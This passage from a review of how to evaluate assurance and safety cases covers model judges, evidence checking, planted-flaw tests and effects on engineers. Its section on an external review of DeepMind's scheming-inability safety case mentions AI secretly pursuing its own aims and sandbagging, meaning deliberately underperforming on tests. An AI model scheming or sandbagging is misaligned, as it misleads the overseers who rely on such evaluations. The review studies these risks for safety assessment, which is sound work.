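Clegg and colleagues also cite several weaknesses from the wider research on model judges. The judges are unreliable when a task needs specialist knowledge, their verdicts change with the wording of the prompt, and the reasons they give may not be the ones that produced the score. Most of the good results in safety-critical settings come from sorting items into categories, where nothing can be left out, but most of the work of reviewing an assurance case isn't this kind of task.

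A judge's preference for long or fluent text would be a particular problem for generated arguments, which tend to be both. The damaged-copy test could detect this preference. Researchers could make one copy of the X-ray case with an added paragraph after each claim that restates it in confident engineering language, and another cut to its bare claims, keeping the evidence the same in both, then compare the scores. If the padded copy scored better than the short one, the judge would be rewarding the prose, and developers who used its scores to choose between drafts would end up with longer arguments that were no safer to rely on.

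## Checking the evidence and the effect on safety decisions

A judge that reads only the text of an assurance case can't tell whether the cited test reports exist, so someone has to open the documents. Gohar and colleagues note that review tools typically check that claims lead to evidence but offer limited support for analysing the evidence itself.

### Opening the test report

A model that copies the label "Testing results" from the X-ray case gets a perfect textual match, even if nobody has tested the timer interlock. A reviewer still has to check whether the test report exists, whether its contents fit the claim, and whether it is strong enough to support it.

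The easiest thing to check is that the cited evidence exists. A program can look up a document if the case gives its number and version, but not if the case cites only "Testing results". Someone has to read the report to check whether it supports the claim, because it may describe an older interlock, record a failure, or cover only whether the timer starts.

Strength depends on what else could explain the result. Suppose the report is genuine and the timer ended all 100 test exposures on time. A reviewer can compare how likely this evidence, E, would be if the claim, C, were true and if it were false:

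```
likelihood ratio = P(E | C) / P(E | not C)
```

A working timer would pass all 100 tests. A timer that sticks once in 50 exposures would pass them all about 13% of the time, so the result is about 7.5 times as likely if the timer works, which is useful support. But a timer that sticks once in 1,000 exposures would pass about 90% of the time. The ratio is then only 1.1, and the engineers would need about 2,000 exposures without a fault to raise it to 7.5. The claim "Timer interlock operating correctly" doesn't specify a tolerable failure rate, so readers can't tell which calculation applies.

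### Waymo's method

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has a method for assessing a safety case from its claims and evidence upwards. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) sets out two criteria for each claim. Procedural support is whether the company has formally specified a process behind the claim, and implementation support is whether the evidence shows that people followed that process. Assessors also score the status of every item of evidence, independently of the claims it supports. The paper provides scoring tables for both claim support and evidence status.

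For the timer interlock, procedural support might come from a written procedure for testing it after every software change, and implementation support from signed records of those tests on this machine. A company with an excellent procedure that nobody follows would do well only on the procedural criterion. The separate evidence score is useful because one document may support several claims. If the test report is still a draft, every claim that relies on it has a problem.

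Assessors look at the scores individually and in aggregate. The individual scores matter more for a safety decision, because ten well-supported claims about software don't make up for an unsupported one about the interlock. Schnelle and colleagues describe the method as a starting point that is not conclusive on its own. The company mainly uses it internally to decide what to improve. Waymo's wider assessment also examines the argument from the top down, which could reveal an omitted hazard.

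Other organisations are adopting similar checks. AVSC (2025), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, published a best-practice document on assessing whether evidence supports the claims in a safety case. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety programs over several months. TÜV SÜD's director of mobility mentioned procedural rigour and implementation evidence, but the announcement comes from the company that was audited.

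To apply the method to a generated case, assessors would need the company's procedures and test records, along with permission to read them, and the case would have to cite particular documents. Most of the systems in the published experiments come with no such files. The wildfire monitoring system from the August 2026 study is a better candidate because the model used the product's own technical documents and the product's owner took part.

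Low scores would also be harder to interpret than those for a human-written case. Suppose a model adds the claim that technicians calibrate the beam every month, and the assessors find no calibration procedure. The claim may be made up, or it may describe something the company should be doing. Either way, it would get the same low score for procedural support, so assessors would also have to record whether the fault lies in the draft or in the company's procedures.

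### Support by sources in medical devices

Medical device makers face a similar problem, with evidence spread across requirements, test reports, complaints and software changes. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* that a model produce "source-linked safety items" instead of finished text. Each item contains a statement, its source documents, its assumptions, any warnings about weak support, and the expert reviewer's decision.

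Their example is an infusion pump with a software change that affects how it detects a blocked line. The model generates the statement that a late alarm may leave a patient without enough of the drug. This item links to the alarm requirement, an earlier failure analysis, a test of alarm delay and a complaint about a late response. It also includes the assumption that staff rely on the alarm, which an expert can check with a hospital.

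Experts would rate the support from the sources as direct, partial, absent or contradictory. The distinction between absent support and contradiction is valuable because a missing test calls for more work, while a failed test may mean that the claim is false. Three of the proposed measures are:

```
source support         = accepted items with sufficient evidence / accepted items
unsupported-claim rate = items making unsupported claims / generated items
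traceability           = items linked to requirements, tests, etc. / items
```

Source support is a share of accepted items, while the unsupported-claim rate is a share of all generated items. Suppose a model generates 100 items, 40 of which make unsupported claims. Experts reject those 40 and another 20 that are trivial, then accept the remaining 40, of which 36 have sufficient evidence. Source support is 90%, but this mostly reflects the experts' work. The unsupported-claim rate of 40% describes the model's output much better. Traceability could be 100% both before and after the experts' review, because an item can link to a document that contradicts it.

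Gangopadhyay and colleagues also want to measure how long experts spend on the items, and to compare the full process with plain prompting and with a model that retrieves documents. They would use unpublished or newly built cases, treat the experts' own analyses as baselines rather than perfect answers, and record disagreements. They would count a larger number of generated hazards as a success only if support or review also improved. The plan, which a project called MedSafe is to carry out, has no results yet.

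### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

The April 2026 review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows what experts can find by checking the evidence. The safety case rests on two claims. The first is that an AI could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances). The second, based on tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

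*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people with backgrounds in system safety, AI governance and machine learning. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, and each worked about a day a week for three months. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then examined its scope, built their own model of the system and worked out how it could cause harm. After going through the argument and weighing the evidence, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case doesn't justify deployment.

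Some of the weaknesses were clear from reading the case itself. It doesn't define "severe harm", and it is unclear whether "internal deployment" means a few teams at DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers found other weaknesses only when they checked the cited evidence. The case cites "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples, only a short paragraph making an analogy with employees. This is an example of the "Testing results" problem in a published case from a leading AI company.

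The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to that premise. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's reported loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so DeepMind could restrict the premise to deliberate sabotage, but then it would need evidence for the restricted version.

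Two reviewers weighed the test results by asking the likelihood-ratio question of whether these results would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because probabilities would have been too subjective. The results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini does poorly on these tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the abilities in actual use. One reason for the weak support is that the case doesn't rule out sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The reviewers found the exercise useful for their own thinking but did not find its outputs directly useful.

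Could any of the cheaper measures have found these problems?

| Weakness in the DeepMind case | Measure most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | Model judge |
| Some steps have no stated justification | Structural check |
| "Threat modelling and examples" leads to a short paragraph | Reading the cited evidence |
| Sources on situational awareness support only a weaker claim | Reading the cited evidence |
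| Ordinary mistakes have caused severe harm | Search for defeaters |
| Test results may not carry over to actual use | Search for defeaters |

These matches are guesses, since nobody has reported running the other measures on this case. Text similarity would not have helped because there is no reference case to compare against. A classifier that compares evidence with claims might have accepted "threat modelling and examples", which sounds like suitable support for a claim about threats. A current model with access to the cited papers might have found the two evidence problems, so those problems are a good test for newer judges.

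The review can't be treated as a set of correct answers, though. DeepMind clarified its top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the paper doesn't record which objections it accepted. Several objections concern documents that the reviewers hadn't seen but that may exist inside the company. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

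### Planting flaws on purpose

Nobody knows how many weaknesses the six reviewers missed. Deliberately damaged cases, like the altered copies of the X-ray case, avoid this problem because researchers know what there is to find.

NASA researchers used a version of this idea before language models wrote assurance cases. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 ways to calculate how confident a reader should be in an argument. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then looked for variants that produced implausible confidence values. They found such variants for nine of the 12 methods. The other three aren't necessarily more reliable, since Graydon and Holloway couldn't reproduce the published example for two of them.

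The X-ray case is small enough to repeat the exercise by hand. In Duan and colleagues' sample figures, reviewers had resolved 16 of 30 doubts about the evidence, or 0.53. The table shows what happens to that share, and to two measures from earlier sections, when someone damages the argument:

| Planted flaw | Word-count cosine | Structural checks | Share of doubts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the interlock's test results | 0.99 | Pass | 0.62 |
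| Reverse the interlock claim with "not" | 0.99 | Pass | 0.53 |
| Drop the interlock claim and all its evidence | 0.93 | Pass | 0.85 |
| Replace the interlock's test report with a failed one, keeping the label | 1.00 | Pass | Falls only if reviewers open the report |

Removing evidence raises the share of resolved doubts, because most of the unresolved doubts concerned the interlock. A developer who chose between drafts by this score would pick the one that never mentions the timer. The last row is the hardest for any measure that uses only the text of the case, because that text hasn't changed. To test evidence checks, researchers therefore have to plant some flaws in the supporting documents.

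Two studies from October 2026 planted flaws on a larger scale, though not in assurance cases. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, took 112 short texts whose arguments people had drawn as diagrams. They damaged the diagrams by removing a required field, duplicating an identifier, pointing a link at an item that didn't exist or making claims support each other in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each of the 404 damaged diagrams three times. It detected every duplicate and every broken link, and 96% to 97% of the other defects in at least one run.

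The models that Yu and colleagues tested in 2025 did worse, missing some duplicate labels. The newer model may be more capable, but the diagrams also had only three to ten nodes. The X-ray case would fit in that range, but the collider case is about fifty times the upper limit.

Gemini also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged diagrams, and for 6% of them its answer changed when the same request was repeated. False alarms matter more when most diagrams are sound. If 5 in 100 diagrams were defective, Gemini would flag those five and about nine correct ones, so roughly two thirds of its flags would be false alarms that someone would have to check. An ordinary program found all the defects without false alarms and took about a millisecond per diagram, compared with nearly three seconds for Gemini.

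Models have more trouble finding errors in how a claim relates to its evidence. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested an exact checker and two model judges on 553 faults planted in research claims, giving all three the same recorded evidence. The checker found every fault. One judge found 342 (62%), and the other, which could use a calculator, found 319 (58%). The faults came from only two papers and one piece of engineering software, so these percentages may not hold elsewhere.

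An exact checker can only assess a claim that someone can translate into a precise test. For example, a program can compare measured times with the limit in the collider claim that a signal arrives in less than 100 microseconds, but "software operating as intended" is too vague to test this way. A case that uses precise claims is therefore easier to check automatically, and an evaluation could credit a model for writing them.

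A planted-flaw test of generated assurance arguments would combine these designs. Researchers would start with a case and its documents, then remove evidence, reverse claims, drop hazards and swap in reports on the wrong version. They would also make harmless changes, such as rewording a claim, because otherwise a judge that lowers its score after every edit would appear to detect flaws perfectly. To compare measures, researchers would need only the share of damaged copies that score lower than the original and the share of harmlessly edited copies that score lower.

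### What changes for the engineers

Even a measure that passed this test would assess only the argument. Graydon and Lehman point out that engineers and reviewers are part of the system that keeps a product safe, and that introducing a model changes their jobs. They list 14 questions about the effects, most of which cannot be answered by scoring a document.

Engineers can discover problems with a system while writing its assurance argument. An engineer who tries to support the claim that the team identified all causes of overradiation may realise that nobody looked at calibration, and then add an independent dose monitor to the machine. If a model fills that gap with a fluent sentence, the design may not change. Graydon and Lehman also ask whether people will still notice counterevidence. Someone who searches the test records for a result to cite may find three failed runs, while a model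 that retrieves the best match for the claim may show only the successful one.

Other questions are about readers, including whether the argument is readable, whether it goes into the right depth, and whether unfamiliar evidence gets the attention it needs. Supervising a model is a different task from writing, and Graydon and Lehman observe that we don't know how well people do it. The DeepMind reviewers mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a weakness of human oversight. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, draws on studies of the same bias in medicine and national security.

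Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking takes most of the effort and that a model mainly saves typing, so the total time saved is hard to judge. The collider team spent 92 days writing its case, and the DeepMind reviewers spent about 80 working days reviewing theirs. If both figures applied to one system, writing and review would take about 172 days. A model that eliminated drafting time would save just over half of that. But if reviewers then needed twice as long because they couldn't ask the author what a claim meant, the saving would shrink to about 12 days, or 7%. The two cases are very different, so these figures only illustrate how much the saving depends on review time.

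Graydon and Lehman suggest checklists of defeaters and patterns of argument as alternatives to a model. These would take much less work to check, since experts can review them once and reuse them on many systems.

There is little evidence from practice. The eight practitioners in the study by Viger's team added about a third of a model's suggested defeaters to their cases. This shows that they found those defeaters worth including, but not that anyone made a better decision. The US National Reactor Innovation Center (NRIC) plans a more realistic trial, described in *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026). It intends to have an AI tool write a preliminary safety analysis for a facility that will test microreactors, first from separate documents and later with a connection to the project's engineering data.

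A controlled trial could directly measure how generated arguments affect approval decisions. Researchers would prepare sound and flawed systems, each with a full set of documents, and randomly assign assessors either a human-written or a generated argument for a system. Some assessors would also get a checklist, and others would get a model to help with the review. Each assessor would decide whether to approve the system, and the researchers would count the flawed systems approved, the sound ones rejected and the hours spent.

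If assessors wrongly approved 20% of flawed systems with human-written arguments and 30% with generated ones, such a trial would need about 290 decisions on flawed systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With thirty assessors per group, each would have to review about ten flawed systems, or somewhat more because the same assessor's decisions tend to be similar.
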